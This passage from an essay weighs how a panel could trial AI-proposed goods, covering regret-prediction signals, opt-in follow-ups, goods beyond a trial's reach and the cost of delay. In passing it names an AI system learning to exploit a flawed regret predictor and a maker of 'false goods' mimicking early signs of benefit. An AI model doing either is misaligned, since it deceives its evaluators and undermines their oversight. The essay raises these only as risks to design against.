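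Even the signal that is easiest to collect would be better than a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, but it is also the furthest from the outcome that matters. A model that predicts regret makes mistakes, and a system trained on its predictions may learn to exploit them. Waiting for real outcomes avoids that problem but still can't detect a false good that nobody regrets. Follow-ups also need a comparison group.

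Critics worry that such follow-ups would invade privacy or impose someone else's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues answer that people should opt in, share as little as possible and be free to overrule the AI. This is reasonable, but people who opt in may differ from those who don't, which again makes the results harder to interpret. Anderson and colleagues also advise repeating the evaluations after every major update. This applies to the closeness programme, because the trial's results may no longer hold if the AI later changes the sessions.

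### Goods that a trial can't reach

Some goods take most of a lifetime to develop. The meditators in Kumar and colleagues' study had practised for an average of about 20,500 hours, which would take 28 years at two hours a day. A one-year trial of the closeness programme could show whether people get on better with their friends, but not whether they would nurse one another in old age. The panel can look for early signs of such goods, but the maker of a false good would copy those signs too.

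Other forms of flourishing need a whole society. The first person in a village to learn to read has nobody to write to, so a trial that taught one villager in a thousand would underestimate the benefits of literacy. A trial that small could also miss a harm that appears only when everyone joins, as with students who use TikTok mainly because the rest of the campus does. Researchers can't randomise civilisations. They can sometimes randomise whole towns, but 20 towns provide much less evidence than 20,000 people randomised separately.

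If a change is permanent, people can't go through a withdrawal period or return to their old life to compare. Suppose an AI proposed an operation that permanently deepened people's capacity for closeness. The panel could first ask for a version that wears off. If that proved impossible, a few well-informed volunteers could have the operation while everyone else waited. Society could still turn back, provided that the volunteers didn't gain the power to decide for everyone else.

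### The cost of waiting

Delay does harm if the good is real. Someone with 40 years left to live would lose a twentieth of the benefit by waiting two years for a trial to finish. In a country where 1 per cent of people die each year, about 20,000 out of every million would die during the trial without having had the chance to benefit.

For most untested proposals, testing is worth the delay. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the good is real, the expected loss from the delay is only half a per cent of the benefit. Accepting the proposal untested, with a possible loss ten times the possible gain, would mean an average net loss of 8.9 times the benefit.

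But nobody should have to run such a trial before starting something that is probably good and can do little harm, such as a choir. Suppose the panel is already 95 per cent sure that a proposal is good, and the possible loss is no bigger than the gain. Accepting it at once is worth 90 per cent of the full benefit on average. A two-year trial that rejected anything that failed one of the four tests would be worth only 59 per cent, because it would turn away a third of good proposals and delay the rest.

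The panel can reduce the harm done by waiting if it lets some people join the programme early, as regulators sometimes allow dying patients to take unapproved drugs. A lonely widow of 85 has less time to wait than a student. But lonely people may also be the easiest to exploit, so someone independent should visit them regularly. A rejection should expire after, say, five years, so that a new panel has to review the programme again.
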